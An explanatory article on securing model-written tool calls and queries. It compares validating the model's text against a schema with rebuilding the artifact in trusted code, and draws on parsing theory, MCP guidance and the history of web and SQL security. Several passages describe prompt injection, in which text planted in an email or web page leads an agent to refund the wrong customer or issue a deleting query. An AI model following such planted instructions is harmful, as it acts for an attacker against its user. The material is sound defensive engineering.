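# Checking AI Outputs: Validating What a Model Wrote versus Rebuilding It from a Specification

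## What checking and rebuilding mean

People read most of what the first chatbots wrote, but other software now acts directly on a growing share of what large language models write. For example, a model may write a query that a database runs, or a payment request that a payment program carries out. An *artifact* is a piece of model output that other software will execute, such as a tool call, an SQL query, a program or a transaction. The *executor* is the component that runs it.

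An artifact may do harm because the model made a mistake or because of *prompt injection*, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone other than its user. An attacker can place such text in an email or on a web page. Corgea's *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, a guide from a security vendor, rates the danger higher for a model with tools than for a chatbot, since the former can act on the planted instructions. To guard against both mistakes and prompt injection, developers often put a *checker*, a component that decides whether an artifact may run, in front of the executor.

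The two broad approaches are checking and rebuilding. *Checking* means parsing the model's artifact, testing it against rules and sending the original text to the executor if it passes. *Rebuilding* means reducing the request to a restricted description, discarding the original text and having trusted code (ordinary program code that the model cannot alter) write a new artifact for the executor. Both depend on a *specification*, a machine-readable statement of which artifacts or descriptions the system allows.

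### The path of a tool call

A *tool call* is a model's request to run a named function with given arguments. Models usually write it as JSON, a text format for data with named fields. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, the developer sends the model a list of tools, the model answers with a call, and the developer's code, rather than the model, runs the function and returns the result. Each function comes with a *schema*, a specification of a data object's fields and their types.

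Programs between the model and the executor repeatedly turn text into data and data back into text. A *parser* turns text into a structure a program can act on, and a *serializer* writes a structure out as text. Suppose a shop's support agent, a model with access to tools, makes a call to refund a customer. The call might travel as follows.

| Component | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
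| Provider's interface or serving software | The model's raw output | A tool name and a string of JSON arguments |
| Agent framework | The provider's reply, then the argument string inside it | A new message to the tool server |
| Gateway | The message, or labels attached to it | The same message |
| Tool server | The message and its arguments | A request to the payment program |
| Payment program | The request, including the amount | A payment |

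Even the start of this path varies between systems. Some agents receive finished calls from the provider, while in others the serving software or the agent framework has to find the call in the generated text. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that one configuration may accept an attempted call that another rejects or retries, depending on the parser and the rules for repairing bad output. OpenAI's interface delivers the arguments as a JSON string inside a larger reply, which the developer's code has to parse separately.

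Many tools are also available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate servers offer tools to models. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the agent's software sends the server a message with the tool's name and arguments, and that the server must validate all inputs. This adds another serializer and another parser. A shell command goes through more hops. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count five in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*: the agent software writes out the call, a wrapper hands it to the shell, the shell parses it, the operating system passes on the arguments, and the target program parses those again. They found that such hops do change calls in everyday use.

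A *parser differential* occurs when two parsers interpret the same text differently, and each additional parser creates another opportunity for one. In *Secure Input Handling*, a set of lecture notes on software security, Poll (2024) observes that one parser may be at fault, but that if the format is vague or ambiguous, it may be unclear which parser is wrong. Differentials can arise even within a single application, because its libraries may each include their own parser for the same format.

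A related gap opens when two components read separate copies of a value. MCP lets servers have chosen arguments copied into the headers of a web request, the short labelled lines sent ahead of the message, so that a gateway can route the call without parsing the message. The gateway then relies on the header while the server acts on the message. If the copies differed, a client could, for instance, route a call to a less secure region and execute an operation meant for a high-security one. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization* therefore requires the server to reject a request in which the copies do not match. Servers should compare integers as numbers, so that 42.0 and 42 count as equal.

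### One refund, handled both ways

Suppose the shop's agent may refund up to 100 euros without approval, and the model writes a refund with the amount "1.500". This means one and a half euros if the point is a decimal separator, as in most English-speaking countries, but fifteen hundred if it separates thousands, as in many European countries.

The quotation marks make the amount a string, which every later program interprets by its own rules. Without them, a correct JSON parser would read 1.500 as one and a half, because a point in a JSON number can only introduce a fraction.

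With checking, the checker parses the call, converts "1.500" to 1.50, finds that this is below 100, and forwards the original text. The payment program uses the point as a thousands separator, so it pays 1,500 euros. Both programs worked correctly by their own conventions, but the customer received an amount that the checker never tested.

With rebuilding, trusted code reads the text once, as 1.50, and stores it as a whole number of cents, 150. It compares 150 with the limit of 10,000 cents, discards the model's text and writes a new call with 150 in a field for cents. The payment program still has to parse this call, but digits alone contain no separator to misread, so the program pays 1.50 euros.

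Rebuilding ensures that the program pays the same amount that the trusted code tested. It does not correct the amount, so if the shop owed the customer 1,500 euros, a refund of 1.50 is still wrong. A more cautious version would reject "1.500" as ambiguous and ask the model again.

The format of the new text also matters. Had the trusted code written "1.50" instead of a number of cents, a payment program that simply drops every point would have read 150 euros, which is above the limit. A strict checker could have stopped the original call by requiring a *canonical form*, the single agreed way of writing a given structure as text, such as digits, a point and exactly two more digits. That rule rejects "1.500" but accepts "1.50", which the same payment program would still misread, so a canonical form protects the shop only if the executor follows it too.

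### A well-formed refund to the wrong customer

Now suppose the amount is fine but the model names the wrong customer, either because it mixed up two account numbers or because it followed an instruction planted in an email. Every field has the right type, the amount is within the limit, and every parser reads the call the same way. A checker that tests only form and amount lets the call through, and a rebuilder that runs the same tests copies the wrong account number into the new call.

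Poll places such problems outside parsing, because flaws in a program's logic or missing access control can remain even when every component interprets its input correctly. To catch the mistake, a system needs information that the call does not contain, such as who complained, which order they placed and whose accounts the caller may access. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol's guidance treats an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, as a name that confers no rights. Under that guidance, servers that authenticate their callers should check the caller's authorization on every call.

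Authorization also has limits, because if the agent may refund any customer, a refund to the wrong one is authorized. Corgea calls the general problem a "confused deputy". When a server uses its own broad privileges instead of the requester's, a manipulated model can reach data and actions that the requester could not.

One remedy is to not have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, as OpenAI advises developers. In OpenAI's example, if the order to refund is known from an earlier step, the refund tool should take no parameters, and code should supply the order number. The model can then no longer mistype or substitute the order, but the refund will still be wrong if the application has recorded the wrong order. MCP also recommends that the software show a call's inputs before making the call, and that a person be able to refuse it. This could catch a wrong account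 number if the person checks it and knows the right one.

### Forms of checking

The simplest checkers are filters on raw text. They search the artifact for forbidden words or characters, or accept only text that matches an approved pattern. Poll considers lists of forbidden patterns more error-prone than lists of approved ones, because it is easy to overlook a dangerous pattern and attackers can disguise a listed one by writing it in an unusual form. Filters also reject harmless input. A ban on quotation marks, meant to protect a database, would reject the name of the Dutch town 's-Hertogenbosch.

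In schema validation, the checker parses the JSON and tests whether the required fields are present and have the right types. Current schemas can also express conditions. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates this with a fictitious bank whose transfer tool requires an approval code for any amount above 10,000. When the agent requested a transfer of 12,500 without the code, the tool server named the missing field, and the agent copied the code from the user's prompt and retried successfully. With an older schema that stated the rule only in a description, the bank's ledger refused the same transfer, but the agent received no reason for the refusal.

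The example also shows that a schema can check only that an approval code is present and correctly written. Confirming that somebody approved the transfer requires the bank's records. The demonstration printed the approval code in the schema, so any client that could read the schema could satisfy the rule. Caldeira notes that a production system would verify the authorization on the server.

A checker can also examine the parsed structure with ordinary code. It might parse an SQL query into a tree and confirm that the query only reads data, or look up whether an order belongs to the customer named in the refund. Such checks can use any information the developer provides, so they are well suited to catching the wrong-customer refund, but someone must first think of the rule.

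The most demanding form of checking is a proof. The checker accepts a program only with a mathematical demonstration that it has some stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and a small program verifies each step of the demonstration. A proof covers every possible run of the program, not just the runs that somebody tested. However, it doesn't cover properties that nobody stated, and its guarantee holds only if whatever executes the program interprets it the same way as the proof's model of the language.

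All of these forms end in the same way: the checker reaches a verdict and the original text moves on.

### Keeping the result and not the text

The best-known argument against checks that report only pass or fail is *Parse, don't validate*, by the programmer Alexis King (2019). King compares two small functions that check that a list is not empty. When the check passes, one returns nothing, and the other returns the list as a new type, "non-empty list", which cannot be empty by construction. The first function does not preserve the result of the check, so programmers must either repeat it later or assume it was done. With the second function, the compiler rejects any program that skips the check.

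King therefore defines a parser as any function that turns less structured input into more structured output, and argues that programs should parse at their boundary, before acting on any of the data. A program that instead scatters tests throughout its code may act on the valid part of an input before detecting that the rest is invalid. Researchers in language-theoretic security, which studies input formats as formal languages, call scattering tests this way "shotgun parsing".

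Poll adopts King's slogan and adds a reason that applies to the refund. A function that only checks whether a web address is valid must parse at least part of it, and the program will usually parse the address again to use it. If the two parsers differ, the check no longer applies to what the program does. Keeping the parsed result avoids the second parse.

King wrote about code within a single program, where a compiler can enforce the advice. A tool call leaves the program, so the value must become text again. Rebuilding extends King's idea across that boundary by having a trusted serializer write the text, so none of the original spelling carries over except where a field copies it by design.

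### Forms of rebuilding

Rebuilding may happen after the model has written a complete artifact. Trusted code parses the artifact, keeps the permitted parts and writes a new one, as in the refund example. Yang and colleagues built a repair tool that does this for some commands in PowerShell, the Windows command language. It parses the script, rewrites the fixed arguments according to the receiving program's rules and serializes the result. If it cannot deliver a call as written, it refuses the call. They aimed for faithful delivery, not safety, so the tool would deliver a harmful command just as faithfully. Rebuilding at this stage lets the model write in the full language, so the parser must handle whatever the model writes.

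Alternatively, the model may produce only a description by filling in a short form, perhaps with the word "refund" and a number of cents, and trusted code writes the entire call. Web designers use the same idea when they offer a calendar instead of a text box for dates. Databases have long offered a version of it in *prepared statements*. The database parses a query with gaps in it before inserting the values, so special characters in a value cannot affect the query's meaning, as Poll explains. Some providers can hold a model to such a form through *constrained decoding*, which at each step of generation blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. Constrained decoding alone is not rebuilding, because the resulting text still comes from the model.

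A third possibility is to execute a stored plan. Developers write a sequence of steps in advance, such as finding the order, calculating what the shop owes and returning that sum to the original card, and the model only selects the plan. A variant fixes the plan from the user's request before the model reads any outside material. Text that arrives later may influence a value, but it cannot add a step. In the refund case, the amount would come from the order record, and the model would never write "1.500". Stored plans are less flexible, because a customer whose problem fits none of them needs a person or a new plan.

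All of these forms still require parsing. Trusted code must parse the model's artifact or description, and even the name of a stored plan is text that a program has to match against a list. The executor must then parse what the trusted code wrote. However, the model's text can express a narrower range of things, so the parser that handles it is smaller. The serializer also becomes a component that can fail. Poll notes that researchers have found injection flaws in libraries that build SQL queries for programmers, and that a programmer can defeat a prepared statement by pasting untrusted text into the query before the database parses it. Some legitimate queries also do not fit a fixed template, such as when users can design their own searches.

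Finally, a system can rebuild one layer of an artifact and leave another untouched. Agent software commonly parses the model's JSON arguments and writes a new JSON message for the tool server. This rebuilds the JSON but copies the strings inside it, so "1.500" would arrive exactly as the model wrote it. MCP's documentation includes an example tool that takes a region and an SQL query, both as strings. Even if the software serializes the message again at every hop, the database still executes the model's SQL.

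## What formal language theory proves about each approach

Formal language theory is the mathematical study of *languages* and *grammars*. A language is any set of strings, such as all correct JSON texts, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in a language. Checking and rebuilding both depend on parsers, and the theory establishes which questions about parsers an algorithm can answer.

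### Valid input as a language

*Language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, applies formal language theory to software that receives untrusted input. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue that a program's valid inputs form a language and that designers should define it explicitly. The code that handles input then acts as a *recognizer*, which should accept every string in the language and reject all others. Many attacks succeed because the recognizer accepts a string it should have rejected, and the program then performs steps its designers never intended.

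Their remedy is to write down the grammar, keep it as simple as the task allows, and preferably generate the parser from it instead of writing one by hand. As King also advises, the parser should recognize the entire input before any other code acts on it.

Sassaman and colleagues also require that components exchanging messages interpret those messages in the same way. Checking depends heavily on this requirement because the checker and the executor each parse the same text.

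### Classes of grammar

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into classes by the form of their rules. The larger classes can describe more languages but are harder to recognize and analyze. In the table below, *equivalence* is the question of whether two grammars generate the same language, and *inclusion* is whether every string of one language also belongs to the other. "Yes" means an algorithm exists that always finishes with the right answer. If no such algorithm exists, the question is *undecidable*.

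| Class | Example | What a recognizer needs | Equivalence decidable? | Inclusion decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Amounts with two decimals, such as 12.50 | A fixed amount of memory | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Correctly nested brackets, such as (()()) | A stack, with one possible move at each step | Yes | No |
| Context-free | Strings that read the same in both directions, such as abba | A stack, and guesses about which move to make | No | No |
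| Context-sensitive | A number of any length written twice, such as 771#771 | Memory in proportion to the input | No | No |
| Unrestricted | The texts of all programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory, and it may never finish | No | No |

A regular grammar cannot describe brackets nested to any depth, because a recognizer with fixed memory can count only a limited number of open brackets. JSON allows lists inside lists, so a JSON recognizer needs at least a stack. The same applies to SQL, but some designers of SQL checkers underestimated this. Several tools approximated the set of acceptable queries with a regular language, and the researchers who built one of them reported that they did not find nesting in practice that a regular language couldn't describe. Sassaman and colleagues examined PostgreSQL's grammar and found four cases of such nesting, including balanced parentheses.

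The third example in the table requires guessing because a recognizer reading left to right cannot detect the middle of the string. Each string still has only one possible structure, so the grammar is unambiguous. The example shows that an unambiguous context-free grammar is not always deterministic, contrary to what Sassaman and colleagues state. A designer who has removed every ambiguity from a format therefore cannot assume that equivalence is decidable for it.

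Many network messages contain a number that gives the length of a later part. Sassaman and colleagues classify such formats as at least context-sensitive, because one value determines the structure of another part of the message.

### Comparing two parsers

A developer who puts a checker in front of a database wants to know whether both accept the same queries. This question has long been known to be decidable for regular grammars, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in the 1990s that it is also decidable for deterministic context-free ones. Alata and Gimenez list these results in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, but they also note that whether one language is included in another is undecidable, even when both are deterministic context-free.

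Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should keep the messages between components within the deterministic context-free class. They also criticize protecting a vulnerable program with a monitor that imitates its input handling. The monitor works only if it interprets input as the program does, so the developer now has to prove two parsers equivalent instead of validating input. A checker that tests an artifact with its own parser raises the same equivalence problem.

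However, undecidability only means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of grammars. People can still prove that two particular grammars are equivalent, and a tool can answer "don't know" in hard cases. When Sassaman and colleagues write that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible for such problems, they go beyond what the theorems prove. The positive results also apply only to parsers described as grammars or as equally simple machines, whereas many real parsers are ordinary hand-written code.

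One way to avoid the comparison is to build the checker from the executor's own grammar. Dejector, a 2005 tool that Patterson helped develop, starts with a set of queries known to be good. It keeps only the rules in PostgreSQL's grammar that those queries use, and a parser generator turns those rules into a recognizer. Any query that passes has the same structure as a known-good one. But the checker is tied to one revision of one database's parser, so it may need rebuilding after an update.

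Rebuilding needs a weaker guarantee than validation does. The executor must accept everything the serializer produces, but the serializer does not have to produce everything the executor accepts. Checking this means deciding whether the serializer's language is included in the executor's. Inclusion is undecidable for deterministic context-free languages in general, but it becomes decidable if the serializer's output is regular, as it is for a fixed template with a number in it.

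The argument follows from standard results that Alata and Gimenez list. Let *R* be the regular set of texts the serializer can write and *L* the set the executor accepts. *R* lies inside *L* exactly when no string in *R* is outside *L*. If *L* is deterministic context-free, so is the set of strings outside *L*. The intersection of that set with *R* is also deterministic context-free, because *R* is regular, and an algorithm can decide whether such a language is empty. According to Sassaman and colleagues, the grammars of PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL are all deterministic context-free, so the argument covers templates for these databases.

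The advantage comes from the small set of texts, not from the rewriting itself. The same argument applies to a checker that accepts only a regular set of artifacts.

### Same strings, different meanings

Two parsers can accept the same strings and still interpret them differently. For example, one grammar groups 8 − 3 − 2 as (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, and another groups it as 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Both grammars generate the same expressions, so an equivalence test would find no difference. The difference appears only in the *parse tree*, the diagram of which parts of a text belong together.

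Even if the checker and the payment program in the refund example build the same parse tree for "1.500", they could arrive at different amounts, because the grammar does not include the rule that turns the tree into a number. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly leave out cases in which two programs decode the same message but act on it differently.

To rely on a checker, a developer therefore needs agreement on which strings are valid, how their parts group together, and what the groups mean. The decidability results in the table concern only validity.

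### Parse tree differentials

Sassaman and colleagues describe disagreements between parsers with a simple model of communication. A sender has a message *M* and encodes it as text, *E(M)*. The receiver decodes the text, which gives *D(E(M))*. Communication has worked if

*D(E(M)) = M*.

If the sender and receiver parse a message differently, the receiver may take an action that the sender did not expect. In a *parse tree differential attack*, an attacker looks for messages that both sides consider valid but parse differently.

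The same idea can be used to audit software. An auditor gives two implementations of one standard the same input in the same state, then lists the differences between their parse trees. Each difference points to an ambiguity in the standard or a mistake in one of the programs. Sassaman, Patterson and a colleague had used this method to find serious flaws in how programs process the certificates that identify websites.

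Longer chains create more opportunities for disagreement. The simplest differential, which the researchers call "zeroth-order", involves encoding and decoding in one format. A first-order differential adds a translation into another format between the two steps, and further translations raise the order. A tool call that leaves the model as JSON, becomes a shell command and then reaches a program as a list of arguments can produce a higher-order differential. An auditor who compares only two JSON parsers would miss a difference that arises in the shell.

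A checker's developers have to compare its parse tree with the executor's for every text that an attacker might get the model to write. A rebuilder never passes the original text to the executor, so its developers only have to check that the executor correctly decodes the serializer's output, which is a smaller set of texts. A differential at the rebuilder's intake can still cause it to misread the request.

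### The dispute over Postel's principle

Much existing software tolerates incorrect input on purpose. Jon Postel, who edited early Internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Many engineers credit this advice with helping the Internet grow. Sassaman and colleagues object that it puts interoperability ahead of consistent parsing, and therefore ahead of security. Two programs that accept the same faulty message may repair it differently.

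Thomson and Schinazi (2023) divide the robustness principle into three parts in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document. They consider it necessary for software to withstand attacks and other software's defects. They criticize the third part, the advice to tolerate input that the standard does not provide for, which they no longer consider best practice in all situations. The record of their later draft shows that an earlier draft by Thomson had "postel-was-wrong" in its file name, but the published position is more qualified.

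Critics of accepting faulty messages argue mainly that it makes errors permanent. If receivers accept a faulty message, its sender has little reason to correct it, and new programs must then accept the same fault to work with existing ones. Workarounds by senders can also entrench faults in receivers. For example, some widely used servers dropped secure connections when a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, an optional field without content. The standard allowed this, but client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

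Some arguments also favor Postel's advice. Its earliest version acknowledged that people might interpret the specification differently, and Thomson and Schinazi agree that specifications are never perfect. They add that tolerance can help a young protocol spread and that flexible formats can suit input from non-experts, such as hand-written web pages. They recommend continually correcting standards and programs, which requires being able to update the software. For flexible formats, they prefer standards that define exactly how to handle each error, so that every program handles it the same way.

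Agent software that repairs a malformed tool call follows Postel's advice to be liberal in what you accept. This is risky with checking, because the checker may repair a copy of the call, approve it and forward the original, which the executor then repairs differently. With rebuilding, only one component repairs the model's text, and the executor receives a correctly written call, though the repair may still be a wrong guess about what the model meant.

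### Writing text that parses back correctly

Rebuilding transfers part of the burden from parsers to serializers, and the theory has a matching requirement for them. For every structure *x* that the serializer may receive,

*parse(serialize(x)) = x*.

This is the *round-trip property*. If it holds, a parser that reads the new text recovers exactly the structure that the trusted code intended.

Parsing a text and then serializing the result usually does not return the same text. A JSON parser, for instance, ignores spaces between fields, so the serializer cannot restore them. A text that does come back unchanged is in the serializer's canonical form. A strict checker can therefore parse an artifact, serialize the result and accept the artifact only if the two texts are identical.

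The round-trip property is easy to violate when a structure contains text from outside. Suppose a serializer places a customer's name between quotation marks, and the name contains a quotation mark. The parser then ends the name too early and treats the rest as commands or other fields. Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe (2015), in *Towards More Security in Data Exchange*, note that earlier definitions of the property assumed that the data had come from a parser and was therefore valid. They extend it to data chosen by an attacker. Rejecting every special character would also be safe, but the system could not then store a book from the publisher O'Reilly, whose name contains an apostrophe.

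Their solution is to encode special characters and define the encoding in the grammar. For each kind of data field, whoever writes the grammar adds a table that lists the special characters and a harmless replacement for each. A generator then produces the parser, the serializer, the encoders and the matching decoders. The encoding has to depend on the position in the document, because the same character can be harmless in one place and special in another. In a web page, for example, the "less than" sign needs encoding in ordinary text but not inside a script. Application programmers who use the generated code no longer have to choose the right encoder. Nail, a tool that Julian Bangert and Nickolai Zeldovich presented in 2014, also generates a parser and a serializer from a single grammar.

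When one language contains another, the serializer must encode the innermost language first and then encode the result for the language around it. The parser must undo these steps in reverse order. For a tool call that carries an SQL query, the serializer must first encode the values for SQL and then encode the finished query as a JSON string.

Hermerschmidt and colleagues also distinguish between "injecting up", in which data breaks out of its field and changes the surrounding document, and "injecting down", in which data stays inside its field but contains something its author should not be able to write. Injecting down is a problem for an online forum that lets users format posts with HTML. Encoding stops data from breaking out, but preventing unwanted content inside a field requires restricting that field to a smaller language.

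In a small test, they ran the generated code on a web page that inserted a user's input in several places. An automatic scanner sent 100 attack strings and raised two alarms, both false. Eleven more strings that they tried by hand also failed. In their acknowledgments, they thank a colleague for finding a vulnerability in an early version of the encoding table for HTML. A generator reproduces any mistake in the table, so the table needs as much scrutiny as a hand-written encoder.

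The guarantee assumes that the parser and serializer come from the same grammar, which Hermerschmidt and colleagues call "an idealized world". In practice, a shop's serializer writes for a payment program whose parser somebody else built. The shop needs that parser to recover *x*, and a round trip through the shop's own parser does not prove that it will.

### Buggy parsing and unintended parsing

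In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) points out that much LangSec research concentrates on faulty parsers, although many attacks don't need one. He separates flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it to another system. In later lecture notes, he calls these *buggy parsing* and *unintended parsing*, and describes attacks of the second kind as exploiting features rather than bugs. In an SQL injection attack, for example, the database parses the query correctly and executes it as designed, but the application has let an outsider write part of the query.

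Generating every parser from a verified grammar would therefore not prevent injection. Poll recommends reducing what the sending program can express, for example with prepared statements, and replacing strings with more structured data types. He also observes that joining strings is a primitive form of serializing, in which the programmer never states what structure the result should have.

If a model follows a planted instruction and writes a valid query that deletes a table, even a perfect SQL parser will accept it. A checker will stop the query only if it has a rule against deletion, and a rebuilder will prevent it only if the restricted description it builds from has no way to request deletion.

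### Injection as a change in the parse tree

In 2006, *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, by Su and Wassermann, gave the first formal definition of an attack on an application that inserts outside text into a query. The inserted text is legitimate if some node in the parse tree of the whole query covers exactly that text and is of a kind the programmer permits, such as a number or a name. Otherwise, the query is an attack.

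Suppose an online store runs a query to list a customer's cards of type 2. The inserted "2" forms a complete number in the query's parse tree. If an attacker instead submits a number followed by another condition, the number becomes part of the programmer's comparison and the condition forms a separate branch. No single node covers exactly the attacker's text, so the query counts as an attack.

Their tool, SQLCheck, enforces the definition in four steps:

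1. It places a marker before and after each piece of outside text, and the markers travel with the text into the query.
2. It parses the marked query with an extended SQL grammar, which allows markers only around complete elements of the permitted kinds.
3. It blocks the query if parsing fails.
4. Otherwise it removes the markers and sends the query to the database.

Su and Wassermann proved that this procedure allows exactly the queries that are valid SQL and not attacks under their definition. Its running time grows linearly with query length for the grammars that common parser generators handle, and with the cube of the length in the worst case. They tested five web applications, each in two programming languages. For each language, the tool blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. However, nobody had designed those attacks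 to defeat this tool, and they acknowledged that an attacker could search for the short random strings it used as markers.

The proof also assumes that the tool's grammar is the same as the database's. Sassaman and colleagues criticize several SQL checkers, including this one, because their developers did not prove the two grammars equivalent. Alata and Gimenez also consider the definition too narrow, because an application might legitimately ask for an incomplete element, such as an operator or part of a table's name. Su and Wassermann had foreseen this case but had found no application in which the input could never form a complete element.

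Alata and Gimenez instead ask whether a language can be safe for every template. They prove that no language containing an infinite regular language is safe in this way. Lists are a simple example, because wherever a list allows one item, it usually also allows an item, a comma and another item. When templates can have two or more gaps for outside text, every infinite context-free language is unsafe. Giving each grammar rule its own opening and closing symbols protects templates with a single gap, but Alata and Gimenez consider this too cumbersome for mainstream languages.

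These results assume that an attacker can place any string in the gap. A serializer that encodes special characters prevents this, so the theorems are a reason to avoid pasting raw text into a template, not a reason to avoid rebuilding. Alata and Gimenez proved that, for a broad class of deterministic grammars, it is decidable whether unexpected text can fit an individual template in which each gap should hold one element, but they did not supply a practical algorithm.

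Both definitions compare the untrusted part of a query with a trusted part. If the model writes the entire query, there is no trusted part. A checker could mark the whole text as outside input, but the text would then form one complete element, a query. Su and Wassermann's rule would accept or reject every query, depending on whether the programmer permits that element. Their definition is useful when the model supplies only values for a query that a programmer wrote.

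### Rice's theorem and restricted languages

The results so far concern the form of artifacts, but developers usually care about what artifacts do. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem that applies to programs in a general-purpose language. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

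Suppose, for example, that a checker could decide for every program whether it will ever pay out more than 100 euros. Take any program *P* that makes no payments, and write a new program that first runs *P* and then pays out 500 euros. The new program exceeds the limit exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker would also determine whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

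The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, so a checker can decide whether a program contains a certain word or has fewer than 100 lines. Useful checks of behavior are also possible if the developer accepts some errors or gaps. A cautious checker may reject every program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. It may also require a proof along with the program, so that someone else has to find the proof. The developer can also let the program run and stop it when it attempts a payment above the limit, which requires no prediction.

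A restricted description language avoids the problem by allowing fewer programs. For example, a language might offer only a fixed list of refunds, each for a stated number of cents, with no loops or conditions. Trusted code can add the amounts and compare the total with the limit, and it always finishes with the right answer. However, this language can't express a request to refund every customer whose parcel arrived late. If its designers add a command for that, they must work out its effects, and if they add unrestricted loops and memory, Rice's theorem applies again.

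Sassaman and colleagues generalize this into a principle of minimal computational power, under which designers treat any added expressive power in an input language as an additional privilege for the attacker. Alata and Gimenez find that simpler languages are not always safer. By their definition, every infinite regular language is open to injection, while some more complex context-free languages resist it when a template has only one gap.

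Developers who use a restricted language still have to verify ordinary code, because somebody has to write the program that carries out the refund. But this program is fixed in advance, so people can review it, test it or prove something about it once, whereas a checker for arbitrary model-written code has to handle a new program each time. Developers can combine the approaches by having a checker accept only code within a restricted subset, which gives the same certainty with the same loss of expressive power.

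### From proofs to running programs

Proofs about grammars usually treat a text as a sequence of symbols, but a program receives bytes. If a checker reads each byte as one character and the database combines several bytes into one, the database may end a quoted string earlier than the checker does. Sassaman and colleagues cite vulnerabilities of this kind in PostgreSQL. Alata and Gimenez note that their theory does not separate the parser from the earlier step that groups characters into words and discards comments. In a language where a comment runs to the end of the line, an attacker can use one to remove the symbols meant to protect the template.

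A specification can also allow input that the program cannot handle. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and finds several cases of this. In one, a correctly formatted picture disabled some Android phones when their owners chose it as wallpaper. While converting the colors, the phone calculated a value that was too large and restarted, then loaded the picture and restarted again. A recognizer for the image format would have accepted the picture. Developers can fix such a gap by correcting the program or by narrowing the specification to what the program handles safely, and Ali and colleagues call for better tools to find these gaps.

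Ali and colleagues also list errors that language-theoretic methods prevent only when invalid input triggers them, such as a program using memory it has already released. As of 2021, they believed that few developers had adopted the methods, and they knew of no study that had tested whether programmers find the tools usable.

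## The record from web, database and document security

Programmers had to choose between checking text and rebuilding it long before language models wrote queries and tool calls. Databases, web pages, web requests and office documents carry text from strangers to software that may act on it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who looked for failures. Their findings show how an approach can fail but not how often it works, because nobody counts the attacks that a defense stopped, and popular software attracts more scrutiny.

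### Databases: escaping and prepared statements

The older defense against SQL injection is *escaping*, in which the program marks each special character in a value, often with a backslash, so that the database treats it as ordinary text. Escaping is a small form of rebuilding, since trusted code rewrites the value. But the database then parses the value together with the rest of the query, so the program's escaping rules must match the database's parser. Poll notes that which characters to escape and how to escape them differ between database products.

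The programming language PHP once had a feature called "magic quotes" that automatically escaped all incoming values. Its default rules did not suit every database. It also escaped a value the same way regardless of where the value would be used, but a company name such as O'Reilly & Sons needs one encoding in an SQL query and another in a web page. PHP's developers eventually decided the feature was a mistake and removed it in 2012.

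Poll recommends that programs keep the original value and encode it only when they write a query or a page. If a program escapes values on arrival, every later function has to know which values are already escaped. Functions that accept both escaped and unescaped values create another problem. An attacker can encode text twice, so that a check examines it after one decoding and another function then decodes it again. A doubly encoded web address crashed Chrome in 2015, apparently in this way.

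Encoding at the end has a drawback too, because by then the program may no longer know which text came from outside. Poll advises encoding everything that is not clearly meant to contain special characters. This includes text from the organization's own database, where an attacker may have stored it earlier.

Prepared statements avoid the problem because the database parses the query, with placeholders for the values, before it receives the values. The program and the database then don't need to follow the same escaping rules. Poll prefers prepared statements to both escaping and validation because of how they work rather than a count of prevented attacks.

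A placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table name, column name or sort direction, which are part of the query's structure. If users may choose the column to sort by, trusted code can compare their choice with a fixed list and write the matching name from that list into the query. Poll gives another example, a query that looks up every user on a list. If the length of the list varies, no single prepared query fits. A program can write a new query with the right number of placeholders, but it is then generating SQL text again.

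Organizations can enforce prepared statements by rejecting code that calls the older database functions, but programmers can still paste outside text into a query before preparing it. Prepared statements also depend on a programmer having written the query, so they offer less protection when a model writes all of it. The section on generated SQL and code covers that case.

### Web pages: sanitizers that rewrite HTML

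In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a script into a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. The script can read private data or act in a visitor's name. Encoding every special character works for sites that display only plain text, but not for forums where users may format their posts with HTML. Poll finds it hard to imagine an equivalent of prepared statements for this case.

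Such sites use an *HTML sanitizer*. It parses the user's HTML into a tree, removes elements not on a list of harmless ones, and serializes the tree as new HTML. This is rebuilding, since the browser never receives the original text. But the browser parses the new HTML and may build a different tree from the one the sanitizer cleaned.

HTML makes such disagreements likely. Browsers repair faulty HTML instead of rejecting it, sometimes by moving elements elsewhere on the page. Pages can also contain drawings in SVG and formulas in MathML, two related languages in which the same tag may follow different rules. How a browser parses some elements also depends on its settings. For instance, the "noscript" element holds content for browsers without JavaScript. A browser that runs JavaScript parses this content as text, but several sanitizers parsed it as markup. Those sanitizers could mistake the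 element's closing tag for part of a harmless attribute and let through a script that followed it.

Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, measured how often sanitizers and browsers parse the same HTML differently. They identified 47 HTML tags with complicated parsing rules and wrote a program that generated 12 million different fragments, each wrapping a simple script in up to 25 layers of difficult markup. They passed each fragment through 11 sanitizers in five programming languages, using the default settings and, where possible, more permissive ones. If the output might still run the script, they loaded it in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari.

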